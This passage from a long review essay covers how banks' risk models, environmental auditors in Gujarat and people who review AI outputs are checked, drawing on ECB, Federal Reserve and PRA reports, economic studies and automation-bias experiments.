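A bank must hold capital, mostly its shareholders' money, in proportion to its risk-weighted assets. These are its loans and investments, each counted according to its risk. Suppose a bank has €100 million of mortgages weighted at 20% and €100 million of company loans weighted at 80%. Its risk-weighted assets are €100 million (€20 million plus €80 million), so an 8% requirement means €8 million of capital. If the company loans should have been weighted at 100%, the bank needs €9.6 million. When a bank uses its own model to set the weights, lower risk estimates save its shareholders money.

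The ECB estimated that the review would raise risk-weighted assets by 12%, or about €275 billion, for the models it examined. At a capital requirement of 8%, that is another €22 billion of capital. The ratio of the banks' core capital to their risk-weighted assets fell by an average of 0.71 percentage points, but the median fall was 0.51, which suggests that the ratio fell much more at some banks.

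The 12% reflects more than the amount by which banks had understated their risk, because the ECB also raised requirements where it was merely uncertain. According to the ECB's *Taming internal models* (2021), it usually did this by multiplying a bank's estimates or setting a floor under them, and both remedies can only raise capital requirements. The total also includes the effect of model changes that the ECB approved during the review. However, the ECB's *FAQ on the Targeted Review of Internal Models* explains that nobody could estimate in advance how the ordered repairs would affect capital, because that depends on how each bank carries them out.

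The way banks defined VaR in their trading models shows no sign of bias in their favour. A 99% VaR based on 250 days of results has to cover all but the worst two and a half days, so a bank must decide whether to use the second-worst loss, the third-worst or something in between. Eight of the 31 banks had chosen a definition that gave lower capital than the ECB's simplified approach, and another eight had chosen a more cautious one.

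The default assumptions look worse. Of 19 models that estimated trading losses from defaults and downgrades, 11 gave some borrowers, typically highly rated governments, less than a 0.01% chance of defaulting in a year. By the same arithmetic that gives 59 seeded errors, a bank would need about 30,000 country-years without a default to support that figure with 95% confidence, or roughly 150 years for every country in the world.

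### What the banks' validators had missed

Banks have to validate these models themselves, so a finding may mean that a validator missed a defect, or that she reported it and nobody fixed it. The ECB's totals do not separate the two. The ECB also cautioned that some findings reflected earlier national readings of the rules, or a lack of clear guidance. A validator who had followed her national supervisor's interpretation could therefore get a finding without having missed anything. For these reasons, the 5,800 findings can't be used to calculate how often validators catch defects.

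The ECB reviewed how 55 banks governed their credit models, found 639 practices that fell short of its expectations, and sent every bank a letter about its shortcomings. It also issued 45 formal findings to 21 banks for outright breaches of the rules. Of these, 14 concerned internal validation, more than any other topic. Banks often lacked suitable analyses or numerical thresholds for back-testing, model stability, overrides, and how well the model separated good borrowers from bad ones. Some had not made their validators properly independent.

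A back-test can be impossible to fail if it has no threshold. If the car-loan bank had not fixed a limit beforehand, its validator could describe 120 defaults against a forecast of 80 as "somewhat above expectations" and move on to the next model.

The ECB did this governance review mainly through documents and questionnaires, plus short visits. These methods can show that a bank has no threshold, but not whether validators at a bank with thresholds act when a model crosses one. The ECB also believed, though it admitted it could not demonstrate this, that governance contributed less than banks' modelling choices to unjustified differences in risk-weighted assets. This is probably right, but the two causes are hard to separate because a poor modelling choice lasts for years only if nobody overturns it.

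The teams examined the validation of trading models on site, in one investigation at each of the 31 banks. They recorded 91 findings on validation and internal back-testing. Of these, 35% were severe, compared with 26% of all findings on trading models. The table shows the three largest groups of these findings, along with one from the back-test that regulators require.

| Subject | Findings | Severe findings | Share of banks with a finding |
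|---|---|---|---|
| Adequacy and completeness of validation | 30 | 13 | 55% |
| Internal back-testing | 26 | 13 | 65% |
| Tests on hypothetical portfolios | 19 | 5 | 58% |
| Profit figures used in the regulatory back-test | 52 | 13 | 94% |

Five banks back-tested their trading as a whole but none of the individual portfolios within it, so an overcautious model of one portfolio can hide a bad model of another. Tests on hypothetical portfolios let a validator try the model on positions the bank does not currently hold, and are similar to tests with seeded errors. Almost all of the findings about hypothetical portfolios concerned banks that had skipped these tests or barely done them.

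The last row matters most because all of these banks were running the test it covers. Banks must leave fees and commissions out of the profit figure, and many did not. Suppose a bank with a VaR of €10 million loses €11 million on its trades and earns €2 million in fees on the same day. That day should count as an exception, but including the fees reduces the loss to €9 million, so it doesn't. The Basel back-test already passes many bad models, and this mistake makes it pass more of them.

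The weakest estimates in credit models were of loss given default, the share of a loan that the bank fails to recover after the borrower defaults. For household and small-business loans, 95% of the investigations of this estimate produced at least one severe finding, compared with 67% for the probability of default. One likely reason is that validators had less to test the estimate against, because a bank knows within a year whether a borrower has defaulted but may wait much longer to learn how much it will recover.

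The ECB followed up with 253 formal decisions, 74% of which restricted how the bank could use a model. A restriction normally stayed in place until the ECB confirmed in writing that the bank had fixed the related problems. A euro-area bank that delayed the fixes had to keep holding the extra capital. JPMorgan's reviewers gave up this kind of pressure once they approved the VaR model.

### Firms that did better and worse in 2007

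The ECB did not try to connect weak validation to losses. The Senior Supervisors Group, made up of seven agencies from five countries, had a chance to do so earlier, when the US market for subprime mortgages (loans to borrowers with poor credit records) collapsed in 2007 and some large firms lost far more than others. The group sent a questionnaire to 11 big banks and securities firms, interviewed their senior managers that November, and published the comparison as *Observations on Risk Management Practices during the Recent Market Turbulence* (2008).

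Most of the losses came from collateralised debt obligations, which pool mortgage securities and divide them into layers. The bottom layer absorbs the first losses, and the top layer, called super-senior, loses money only after every layer below it is used up. Rating agencies gave the super-senior layer their highest grade, and several firms kept large amounts of it on their books at or near full value. These securities had little price history, so some firms estimated their risk from the past prices of top-rated company bonds. They assumed that investments with the same rating behave alike. Unlike an ordinary bond, however, the super-senior layer becomes more sensitive to each further default as losses reduce the layers below it.

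Firms that fared better had doubted the ratings and built up their own staff to value the underlying loans. When trading dried up, some of them made their traders sell a small part of a holding to see what price it would fetch. If a firm values $1 billion of securities at 98 cents on the dollar, then sells $20 million of them and gets only 80 cents, its valuation of the whole holding may be about $180 million too high. Such a sale has a cost, and the supervisors noted that a firm still had to judge whether there was enough trading to make the price reliable. It is still a very good test of a firm's assumptions, because the price a buyer pays doesn't depend on the firm's model. Some firms got similar evidence without selling anything, by watching for disputes in which a trading partner valued the same kind of security lower.

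The better firms also measured the same position in several ways, including simple totals that involve no assumptions. Some firms had bought bonds along with insurance against default, and calculated their net risk as zero by assuming the two prices would keep moving together. A manager who saw only the zero could not tell whether the firm held $100 million of these trades or $10 billion.

The warning from VaR came late. Firms reported between two and sixteen exceptions in the third quarter of 2007, although a 99% VaR should produce fewer than one. By then, the worst assets were too expensive to sell or hedge. Some of the better firms had identified the danger by mid-2006, partly because their consumer-lending staff told the people packaging mortgages that more borrowers were defaulting.

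The supervisors reported that the independence of risk staff had not come up as a problem at any of these firms. However, risk staff at the firms that struggled had less contact with business managers. A validator who never talks to the lending desk will not hear that it has relaxed its standards. Close contact can also be dangerous. At Credit Suisse, a former salesman for the Archegos account ran the unit that was supposed to control that account.

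The supervisors compared many practices across only eleven firms, so some differences would appear by chance. They also knew which firms had lost money before they asked their questions, and managers who have just avoided a disaster tend to remember good judgement more readily than luck. The supervisors called their conclusions interim, and much worse losses followed in 2008. The evidence on valuation is the most convincing, because the tests applied directly to the assets that caused most of the damage. An enlarged version of the group announced in the New York Fed's *Senior Supervisors Group Issues Report on Risk Management Practices* (2009) that weaknesses in governance and incentives persisted despite recent progress.

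### British banks and their AI models

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, set out five principles for managing model risk in *SS1/23* (2023), which took effect in May 2024. In October 2025, the PRA met 21 firms to discuss how the principles applied to AI. Its slides, *Model Risk Management AI and ML Roundtable* (2025), describe what it had observed. The PRA gave no counts, so the slides are evidence that a weakness exists but not of how common it is.

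At some firms, the written policy did not match the records. The PRA gave the example of a firm whose policy rated every AI model as at least medium complexity, while its inventory listed AI models as low. A procedural check would have caught this, since anyone with both documents could see the mismatch. Firms also tended to monitor important models more often without saying what result would be bad enough to act on, like the euro-area banks with no thresholds. The PRA added that checking every six months may be too slow for a model that keeps adjusting itself.

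Its most worrying point was about the tools reviewers use to understand AI models. Explainability methods score how much each input contributed to a model's output, and the popular ones assume that the inputs are unrelated, which is rarely true. At the car-loan bank, people with higher incomes probably also have larger debts, and a method that ignores this may attribute the effect of one input to the other. Bank of England researchers tried several methods on data for which they knew the true order of importance. In some rankings, the 35th most important input came second. A validator who approves a model because the ranking looks sensible may be judging the method's mistakes rather than the model. The PRA also warned that firms often test AI models on clean data and then use them on messy data, which makes the test results too optimistic.

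In September 2025, the PRA wrote to selected lenders that model risk remained elevated and that they should challenge how well their processes respond to changing risks, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *PRA Dear CFO letter thematic feedback on accounting for IFRS 9 ECL* (2025). In a later letter to bank chief executives, *UK Deposit Takers Supervision* (Gerken and Wallis, 2026), the PRA asked firms with known shortcomings in model risk to prioritise fixing them.

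### The Federal Reserve reviews its own models

Every year since 2010, the Federal Reserve has used its own models to estimate how the largest US banks would fare in a hypothetical recession, and has used the results to judge their capital plans. It expects its staff to follow SR 11-7, the guidance it wrote for banks. The Federal Reserve OIG's *The Board Identified Areas of Improvement for Its Supervisory Stress Testing Model* (2015) examined whether staff followed that guidance.

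About 85 employees validated the stress-test models over two months, alongside their ordinary jobs. The inspector general's staff interviewed ten of them and read their reports. Nine described something that had limited their work, such as a shortage of time or late access to the data, but only three had mentioned any limitation in their reports. A manager reading the other six reports could not have known that those reviews were incomplete.

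One team decided not to validate a model bought from an outside company because it was widely used and therefore trusted. The team did not write this down either. Wide use is some evidence that a model runs without obvious faults, but not that it suits the Federal Reserve's purpose. Everyone who relied on the model would also share any error in it.

Developers could also change a model after the review period, sometimes in response to the reviewers' findings. By then the reviewers had gone back to their regular jobs. Some looked at the changes a year later, after the Federal Reserve had used the model, and some never heard about them. The Federal Reserve's validation unit had concluded that models with substantial late changes had a much higher risk of error.

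Conflicts of interest cannot easily explain what these reviewers left out, because they had no sales manager waiting for their signature and no bonus that depended on a launch. The inspector general blamed the report form, which had no section for limits on the review. The Federal Reserve added one in 2015, with examples. This was a simple and sensible fix, although a reviewer can easily fill the new section with a stock phrase.

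Reviewers also had little chance to improve. The validation unit rated their work but did not formally show them the ratings. One reviewer was rated so low that he was supposed to receive feedback before taking part again, but he received none and returned the following year.

In 2014, before the inspector general reported, the unit compared its own practices with SR 11-7 and found several fundamental gaps. It acknowledged that similar problems at banks had typically led to formal findings. The inspector general's evidence has limits, because his office chose a small sample that leaned towards high-risk models and did not test whether any of the stress-test models was wrong. Seven years after his report, the Federal Reserve OIG's *The Board Can Enhance the Effectiveness of Certain Aspects of Its Model* (2022) looked at two other supervisory models and recommended a formal record of each validation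 finding, with a named person responsible for the repair and a planned date.

### The dispute over paperwork

Critics of bank supervision think examiners reward good documents more than good judgement. Their best example is Silicon Valley Bank, where few of the open findings concerned the risk that destroyed it. In late 2025, the Federal Reserve told its examiners to focus on material financial risks and pay less attention to procedures and documentation. Since April 2026, under SR 26-2, supervisors no longer criticise banks merely for not following the model guidance. Opponents of these changes reply that fixing a model is expensive and that a bank has little reason to do it if an examiner's objection has no consequences.

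In its review, the ECB often ordered banks to better document, analyse and justify their approach where the rules let them design their own. It was more likely to order a change where the rules were specific, as with the calculation of default rates. The critics have a point, because a bank can answer a demand for better documentation with a longer document, and the assumptions that matter most are often the ones the rules leave open. Still, a demand for justification can work if the examiner is willing to reject the answer. For example, a bank asked to justify a default probability below 0.01% would then have to find some evidence or raise the number.

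The ECB's experience supports the opponents on the value of pressure. Banks that had improved their models before the review faced only moderate increases in capital, while banks with serious breaches in the models for their main portfolios faced large ones. The prospect of the review gave all the banks a reason to start improving their models, although well-run banks may simply have been better prepared for everything. The Federal Reserve's validation unit is a partial counterexample because it identified its own failings without any threat from an examiner, though it did so almost three years after the Federal Reserve had issued the guidance to banks.

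Britain is also trying to reduce the burden on firms. Gerken and Wallis announced that the PRA would begin moving its remaining firms from a yearly to a two-yearly cycle of formal review meetings, partly for this reason. They argued that the longer cycle had worked well at other firms and left more time for fixing important risks. Supervisors keep working between meetings, but an AI model that adjusts itself could change a great deal in two years.

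Much of the disagreement is about when a weakness counts as material. A missing back-test looks like missing paperwork until the model turns out to be wrong, as Silicon Valley Bank's examiners learned. An instruction to focus on material risks would have helped if it had led them to investigate the breached limit on economic value in 2020, but harmful if they had taken it to mean waiting for a loss.

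## Statistical studies and field experiments on reviewers' incentives

Examiners' findings rarely show whether weak validation comes from poor incentives, low competence or little influence. Economists have tried to separate these explanations by looking for cases where almost everything else stays the same, such as one borrower assessed by two banks, or one auditor working under two sets of rules.

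The bank studies mostly measure models, not reviewers. They still matter here because supervisors had approved many of the models, so any bias in those models had passed their review.

### One borrower, two banks

In 2007 German banks gained the option of using their own models to set the capital they hold against company loans. Banks that took it switched one portfolio at a time, as the supervisor approved each model, typically over several years. Meanwhile, they also estimated the chance of default for borrowers in portfolios still awaiting approval, but those estimates did not affect their capital. In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2015) compared the two kinds of portfolio using the central bank's records of loans of at least €1.5 million from 2008 to 2012. The records included loans from the 45 banks (out of 1,603) that chose the new approach.

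When one of these banks has an approved model, a lower estimated default probability saves it capital. Estimates from approved models were 22% to 45% lower than those from models still awaiting approval, depending on the method of comparison. They were also lower for loans to the same company in the same year, although two banks estimating the same company's chance of default within a year should agree on average. Approved models gave an average default probability of 1.8%, compared with 2.6% for models awaiting approval, but the loans under approved models defaulted slightly more often in every year of the study.

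The banks seem to have known they were underestimating the risk, because they charged about 0.9 percentage points more interest on the loans for which they reported lower risk. The bias was also largest where it saved the most capital. Under the capital formula, cutting a default probability from 1% to 0.5% reduces risk-weighted assets by about 30% of the loan, while cutting it from 3% to 2.5% reduces them by only about 8%. On a €10 million loan with an 8% capital requirement, the first cut lowers the required capital by €240,000 and the second by €64,000. Behn and colleagues found a clear extra underestimate for low-risk companies and no statistically significant one for high-risk companies, a pattern that an honest modelling mistake would have no obvious reason to follow.

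The comparison has weaknesses. Banks did not choose at random which portfolios to switch first. They usually started with those for which they had the most data, which should have made the approved models better, so this probably understates the result. Banks might also have made the waiting models overcautious to please the supervisor, and those models predicted slightly too many defaults in four of the five years. But caution in those models cannot explain why the approved models predicted too few in all five. The evidence on interest rates is weaker, because the researchers had to infer the rates from companies' total interest payments and could do so for only a small part of the sample. The published version, *The limits of model-based regulation* (2022), keeps the main conclusion and reports more bias at banks that stood to gain more from it.

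Before approval, each bank had to show that it had used the model internally for at least three years and that the model predicted neither too many defaults nor too few. This was a real test of the models' assumptions, and they passed. But their estimates did not yet affect the bank's capital, so the result is weaker evidence than it seems of how a bank will use the same model once a low estimate saves it money.

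### Fifteen banks, one loan

Very large companies often take out syndicated loans, which are single loans shared by a group of banks. Each bank estimates the risk separately. *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2014) uses the estimates that 15 large banks reported to US supervisors for 14,870 of these loans between 2010 and 2013. It compares each bank's estimate with the median for the same loan in the same quarter.

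The banks that were consistently below the median tended to be those with the least capital. Default probabilities differed by as much as one percentage point between a low-capital and a high-capital bank, enough to change the risk-weighted assets for a typical loan by about a third.

Banks with bold managers might hold little capital and also sincerely see little risk. To test this explanation, Plosser and Santos compared each bank with itself over time, which removes lasting differences in management attitudes. The link between low capital and low risk estimates remained, and it was stronger for large loans and for loans to private companies, whose finances are harder for outsiders to check. Low-capital banks' estimates were also a poorer guide to the interest rates on the loans those banks arranged, whereas a bank that believed its estimates would have set rates to match them.

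This is a correlation, and incentives may not be the cause. A bank that is losing capital may also be losing its best risk staff, which would be a problem of competence. The researchers also compared the banks with one another and not with later defaults, so they showed that disagreement varies with capital, but not which bank was right. The median could be wrong too. The published version, *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (2018), reports the same pattern.

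With this method, a supervisor who collects several estimates of the same risk can see within months whose estimates are always low, without waiting for a default.

### Too cautious in calm years

*The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) uses 497 quarterly records of value-at-risk (VaR) and exceptions, which are days when losses exceeded VaR, from some of the largest banks in the United States, Europe and Canada. A riskier portfolio should have a higher VaR, so too many exceptions to a 99% VaR suggest that the figure was too low, not simply that the bank took large risks.

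| Period | Average exceptions per bank per quarter |
|---|---|
| 2002–2006 | 0.09 |
| 2007–2009 | 1.52 |
| 2010–2013 | 0.15 |
| Whole period | 0.54 |
| Expected from an accurate model | 0.63 |

Over the whole period, the models looked about right. But in the calm years before the crisis, a VaR that was supposed to cover 99% of days covered nearly 99.9% of them. *How Accurate Are Value-at-Risk Models at Commercial Banks?* (2002), by Jeremy Berkowitz and James O'Brien, found something similar at six large US banks in the late 1990s. The banks' VaR figures were often too conservative, and a simple forecast based on each bank's past trading results did about as well as the bank's own elaborate model.

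This suggests that banks don't always shade their models in their own favour, since an inflated VaR ties up capital. A bank with plenty of capital may accept that to avoid exceptions and the questions that follow them. Banks may also look more cautious than they are because many wrongly counted fees as trading profit, as ECB inspectors found.

The bias seems to depend on how badly a bank needs the capital. Begley and colleagues found that when a bank's equity fell by one standard deviation, it had 1.17 additional exceptions in the next quarter, more than twice the average number. They adjusted for lasting differences between banks and for shocks that hit every bank in the same quarter. The main doubt is that the banks hurt most in 2007–2009 may have lost capital and had the worst models for the same reason.

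The researchers compared banks on either side of the boundary between the green and amber zones of the Basel back-test. A bank with four exceptions in the past year has a good reason to avoid a fifth, while a bank with five has already incurred much of the penalty. Banks just above the boundary had almost five times as many exceptions in the following quarter as banks just below it. The researchers argue that model quality is unlikely to change sharply at that point, which is reasonable. But exceptions come in clusters, so a bank with five is more likely than a bank with four to have another soon, whatever its motives.

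In *Strategic Risk-Modelling by Banks*, Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova collected the choices banks make when they calculate VaR, such as the simulation method and the amount of past data, and found that banks with little equity tended to choose less conservative methods. A bank that uses one quiet year of market data will usually get a lower VaR than one that also includes 2008, and it can defend either choice. As with the prices JPMorgan's traders recorded, a validator would learn more from recalculating the VaR with the alternatives the bank rejected, and counting how many would have raised it, than from judging each choice separately.

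These results may not describe banks today. In *Severity over quantity. Drivers of supervisory capital add-ons in internal ratings-based models*, Beyer and Kund caution that many of the older studies use data from rules that regulators have since replaced. They also cite supervisory data suggesting that a sizeable share of models do not understate risk, partly because some banks add a safety margin to their estimates. Their own data cover 267 inspections between 2014 and 2020 that led to a bank having to hold more capital. The severity of the defects inspectors found explained the size of the increase, but the number of defects did not. This is partly by design, because the ECB imposes an increase when severe defects suggest that a bank has underestimated its risk. Even so, it is a good reason not to judge reviewers by how many findings they write.

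### Rank, loyalty and rotation

In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013), Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli measured the influence of risk staff at US bank holding companies with an index based on factors such as whether the chief risk officer was a senior executive, how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's, and how often the board's risk committee met. Banks that scored higher before the financial crisis had fewer bad loans and less extreme losses during it.

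This fits the regulators' view that challengers need rank, but it is only a correlation. A cautious board may both appoint a powerful risk officer and avoid subprime mortgages, in which case the appointment reflects the board's caution rather than causing it. The index also measures the risk officer's position, not how she used it. Credit Suisse's credit risk department was formally independent of the business, yet it agreed to the milder stress scenario for Archegos.

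The evidence is better on how reviewers' employers affect their judgments. Federal and state agencies take turns examining many state-chartered US banks on a fixed schedule. Both agencies use the same rating scale, and the bank cannot choose which one examines it next. Sumit Agarwal, David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi used this rotation to compare the agencies in *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014). Federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often as state examiners did, and state examiners partly reversed this by upgrading more often.

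Banks failed more often where state regulators were more lenient relative to federal ones, although stricter examiners are not necessarily more accurate. The difference in leniency seems to come mostly from the weight state agencies give to the local economy, and partly from their smaller resources. The study found no support for the popular theory that examiners are lenient because they hope banks will hire them. Because a fixed schedule determines which agency examines a bank, the study is close to an experiment on the effect of changing the agency. It can't separate the effect of the agencies' incentives from that of their competence, since federal examiners differ from state examiners in both.

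Banks also reported worse loan quality and held more capital under federal examiners. Rotation was useful because the new examiner answered to somebody else. A bank that rotates validators within one department, under the same manager, should expect less benefit.

Mosk, Ongena and colleagues found a similar pattern in Europe after 2011, when the European Banking Authority required banks to raise their capital ratios. Banks met the target partly by changing the adjustments used to calculate regulatory capital, without a matching increase in equity or reduction in risk. They relied on this much more in some countries than in others, which suggests that some national authorities were lenient with their own banks.

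### The audit market in Gujarat

The strongest evidence on reviewers' incentives comes from a trial in the Indian state of Gujarat, where a group of economists, unlike the researchers who studied banks, could decide who got which reviewers.

Since 1996 Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to submit an environmental audit every year. Each factory chose and paid its own audit firm. The auditors were supposed to visit three times, measure pollutants in the factory's waste water and chimney gases, and send the results to the factory and the state regulator. The rules looked strict because audit teams needed scientific qualifications, the regulator could revoke a dishonest firm's licence, and no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row.

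Factories paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit. A proper audit of a textile factory, the most common type, would have cost the auditor about 40,000 rupees, so an honest auditor would have lost about 16,000 rupees on each one. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) infers that auditors often skipped some of the measurements.

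Working with the regulator, the economists randomly selected about half of the 473 eligible factories in two industrial regions for a new system, which ran through 2009 and 2010. They randomly assigned each factory an auditor and paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Staff from engineering colleges then repeated 20% of the measurements, unannounced and usually within two weeks. Where nobody can plant a defect, these back-checks serve much the same purpose as seeded errors. In the second year, the economists also tied pay to accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

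Near the end of the second year, the colleges also checked some factories under the old system, without warning the auditors that this might happen.

### What happened to the readings and the pollution

Under the old system, many of the auditors' readings were false. Auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for particulates, a harmful form of air pollution, but the figure in the back-checks was 59%. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, low enough to pass without looking suspiciously clean. In the back-checks, 19% of readings fell in that range.

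The table gives approximate results for all the pollutants together.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings over the limit, according to back-checks | 44% | 39% |
| Readings over the limit, according to auditors | 16% | 33% |
| Violations missing from the audits, in percentage points | 29 | 5 |

The new system removed about 80% of the false passes. Under the old one, auditors reported about 35 violations for every 100 that existed, so they detected at most about 35% of them. Under the new system, they reported about 86 for every 100.

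Some of the disagreement between auditors and back-checks may be honest, but this can explain only a small part of the original gap. Factories knew when the auditor was coming and could run their filters that day, whereas the back-checks came as a surprise. But factories in the new system also knew when to expect their auditor, and they had more reason to clean up for the visit.

The most informative comparison is within the audit firms that worked under both systems at once, nine in the first year and 15 in the second. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a passing reading under the new system. They already had the staff and skill to measure pollution, so the difference came from incentives rather than competence. Because the comparison is within the same firms, the result also does not depend on better firms having joined the new scheme.

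About six months after the last audits, the economists measured pollution at factories in both groups. It averaged 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system. The fall was mainly in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero. A few extremely dirty factories raise the estimate, which drops to between 0.11 and 0.14 if their highest readings are capped.

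The improvement came almost entirely from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. The regulator's pattern of enforcement probably explains this. It threatened closure or cut off power in over 70% of cases where its inspectors found a factory at more than ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases below one and a half times the limit. The closest the trial comes to evidence about influence is that accurate reports changed behaviour only where a bad report had serious consequences.

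### Which part of the package worked

The trial cannot isolate the effect of each change, because every factory in the new system got all of them. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. If factories still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would bring auditors business even with back-checks. If randomly assigned auditors were paid less than the work cost them, they would still skip it. Without back-checks, an auditor could keep the higher fee, or share it with the factory, and report whatever the factory wanted.

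Reported pollution in the new system had been falling each season, but it jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the accuracy bonus began. There was no such jump under the old system. This is some separate evidence that accuracy pay made auditors more honest, but the comparison was not part of the random design. More firms also joined the scheme that year, and the economists had just shown each auditor how the accuracy formula would have scored its first-year readings. That feedback alone might have had some effect.

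The evidence on back-checks is weaker still. Auditors whose work had recently been back-checked became more accurate at factories in the old system, perhaps because they realised that someone might check their work there too. Higher pay alone was probably not enough. Audit firms that worked under both systems had the extra money whichever factory they visited, yet they reported accurately mainly where someone was checking.

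The old system rotated auditors by limiting them to three years with a factory, but it still produced false reports. An auditor who has to leave after three years still needs the next factory to hire him. Duflo and colleagues also cite Strobl and Xia's comparison of credit ratings for companies rated both by an agency that the companies pay and by one that investors pay. The ratings differed more when the company-paid agency had more business at stake. These findings suggest that who selects and pays reviewers matters more than how long they stay, although no study here tests the two against each other.

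Gujarat adopted the main reforms statewide in 2015. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* describes software that assigns auditors at random, so neither the factory nor an official can choose them. 3ie's *Improved Gujarat's third-party environmental audit norms* says the new rules also include a set fee and rechecks by experts. The economists belong to J-PAL, a research network, and 3ie supported the study, so both organisations have some interest in presenting it as a success. J-PAL gives no accuracy figures for the statewide scheme. The economists noted that the effect could fade if back-checkers began to collude with auditors, and two years may be too short to reveal that risk.

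### How far this is from reviewing AI

The situations in the bank studies differ greatly from that of an employee who approves an AI system's credit memos. She did not build the system and usually gains nothing if its errors lean in one direction, but she is tempted to finish quickly. The studies are closer to the situation of a company that tests its own AI system and can launch it only if the result is good. The German result is a warning for such a company, because an accurate test can become inaccurate once something valuable depends on its score.

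The Gujarat experiment is closer to the employee's situation because individual reviewers made repeated judgements against a fixed standard. A company could copy parts of the scheme fairly easily. It could draw each reviewer by lot from a group that the product team neither manages nor pays, and have someone else repeat a fifth of the reviews. But the auditors in Gujarat knew how to measure pollution, and the colleges could reliably check their readings with the same equipment. If nobody can tell whether an AI system's analysis is right, a back-check gives the company only a second opinion, which may also be wrong, and a bonus for agreeing with it may only teach reviewers to guess what the checker will think.

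The price of the audits may be the easiest part to apply. The price alone was reason to suspect that an audit sold for 24,000 rupees did not include 40,000 rupees of work. Similarly, if a bank expects an employee to approve 100 memos in an eight-hour day, she has less than five minutes for each. If a full check takes 20 minutes, the bank can tell from her workload that she cannot be fully checking every memo.

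## Experiments with people who review AI outputs

Researchers who study how people review AI can plant errors in the AI's output and count how many the reviewers catch. This is easier than checking the auditors in Gujarat, where economists had to measure the same chimneys again to find out which auditors to believe.

Most of this research concerns automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation without adequate checking. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a study of AI systems that look for security flaws in software, divides the resulting mistakes into errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it.

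### The evidence up to 2024

In the best-known experiment, Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists an AI system's suggested rating for each of 40 mammogram cases and deliberately made 12 of the suggestions wrong. According to the summary in *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026), inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of cases correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong, compared with 82.3% and 45.5% for very experienced radiologists.

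These falls overstate the harm, because correct suggestions will have helped some readers who would otherwise have been wrong. A more useful comparison is with the AI itself, whose suggestions were right in 70% of cases. Averaged over all 40 cases, the very experienced readers were right about 71% of the time, so they added almost nothing to the AI, while the inexperienced readers made its results worse, at about 62%.

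Some of this may be deference to advice of any kind. In an experiment by Gaube and colleagues, people wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Wrong advice made readers less accurate whichever label it carried.

Fabrizio Dell'Acqua gave recruiters AI systems of different quality and found that recruiters with the better AI put in less effort and judged applicants less accurately. The checking condition predicts the lower effort. In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues combined the results of 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone. Working together tended to improve performance where people were better than the AI and worsen it where the AI was better. This is discouraging for people who hope to supervise systems more capable than they are.

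### Catching an error and acting on it

*EduPanel* (2026) tested experts on an AI system that rates videos of teaching. The researchers planted errors in some of the ratings and asked the experts how far they agreed with each one. If a low agreement score counts as an objection, the experts objected to 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 51% of the errors where the AI reported something that was not there, and 40% of those where it missed something that was. At these rates, if 2% of real ratings were wrong, about 1.3% of the ratings the experts accepted would be wrong.

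The false alarms matter as much as the catches, because a reviewer can catch more errors simply by objecting more often. Signal detection theory separates skill from suspicion. It measures skill, or sensitivity, as

d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

where z converts a rate into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. The *EduPanel* experts have a d′ of about 1.1. Ana, the careful reviewer in the earlier example, has 2.5, and Ben has zero. An expert who became more suspicious but no more skilled could catch 61% of the planted errors instead of 44%, but she would also object to 20% of the correct ratings instead of 10%. An intervention improves a review only if it raises detection by more than suspicion alone would.

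The experts had also rated the videos themselves and could revise those ratings. They revised 21% of them where the AI's rating contained a planted error and 17% where it was correct, a difference that could be due to chance. Leaving a rating alone is the right response when the AI's rating is wrong, and only 17% of the revisions on planted errors were misdirected. But although the experts could often tell good AI ratings from bad ones, this seems to have had little effect on when they changed their own.

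### Judging first

Reviewers who write down their own answer before seeing the AI's cannot simply copy it. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested this and other ways of making people stop and think, and found that they reduced over-reliance on the AI. Islam, Sami and colleagues (2026) note in *Usable Is Not Enough* that people also rated such designs less favourably than ones that demanded little effort. A company that lets reviewers choose their preferred interface may therefore end up with one that makes them less careful.

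In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), cadets at the US Military Academy and members of the public made an identification before seeing advice from an AI system, and could then change their answer. The public switched to wrong advice at a rate of 9.0% (143 cases) and the cadets at 3.9% (20 cases). These rates look very low beside the mammography results, but the tasks have little in common. The experiment also cannot show how much judging first helped, because no group saw the advice first.

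*Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) tested experts who mark brief awakenings in overnight sleep recordings. AI help was most useful as a quality-control step after the expert had marked the recording. Experts who used it this way, with a system that showed its reasoning, often counted awakenings more accurately than the AI, and the count matters for diagnosis. Experts with AI help generally did no better than the AI alone at identifying individual awakenings.

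We don't yet know whether reviewers who judge a case before seeing the AI's answer catch more errors or just reject more answers. Studies of over-reliance count how many wrong suggestions people accept, and someone who ignores the AI completely will accept none. There is good reason to expect some real improvement when the reviewer can do the task herself, because she can look for errors where her independent answer differs from the AI's. But she has to do the whole task every time. At the car-loan bank, she would have to read the applicant's documents and draft her own figures before opening the AI's memo, so the bank would save little by using the AI.

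### Reasons for agreement, and explanations

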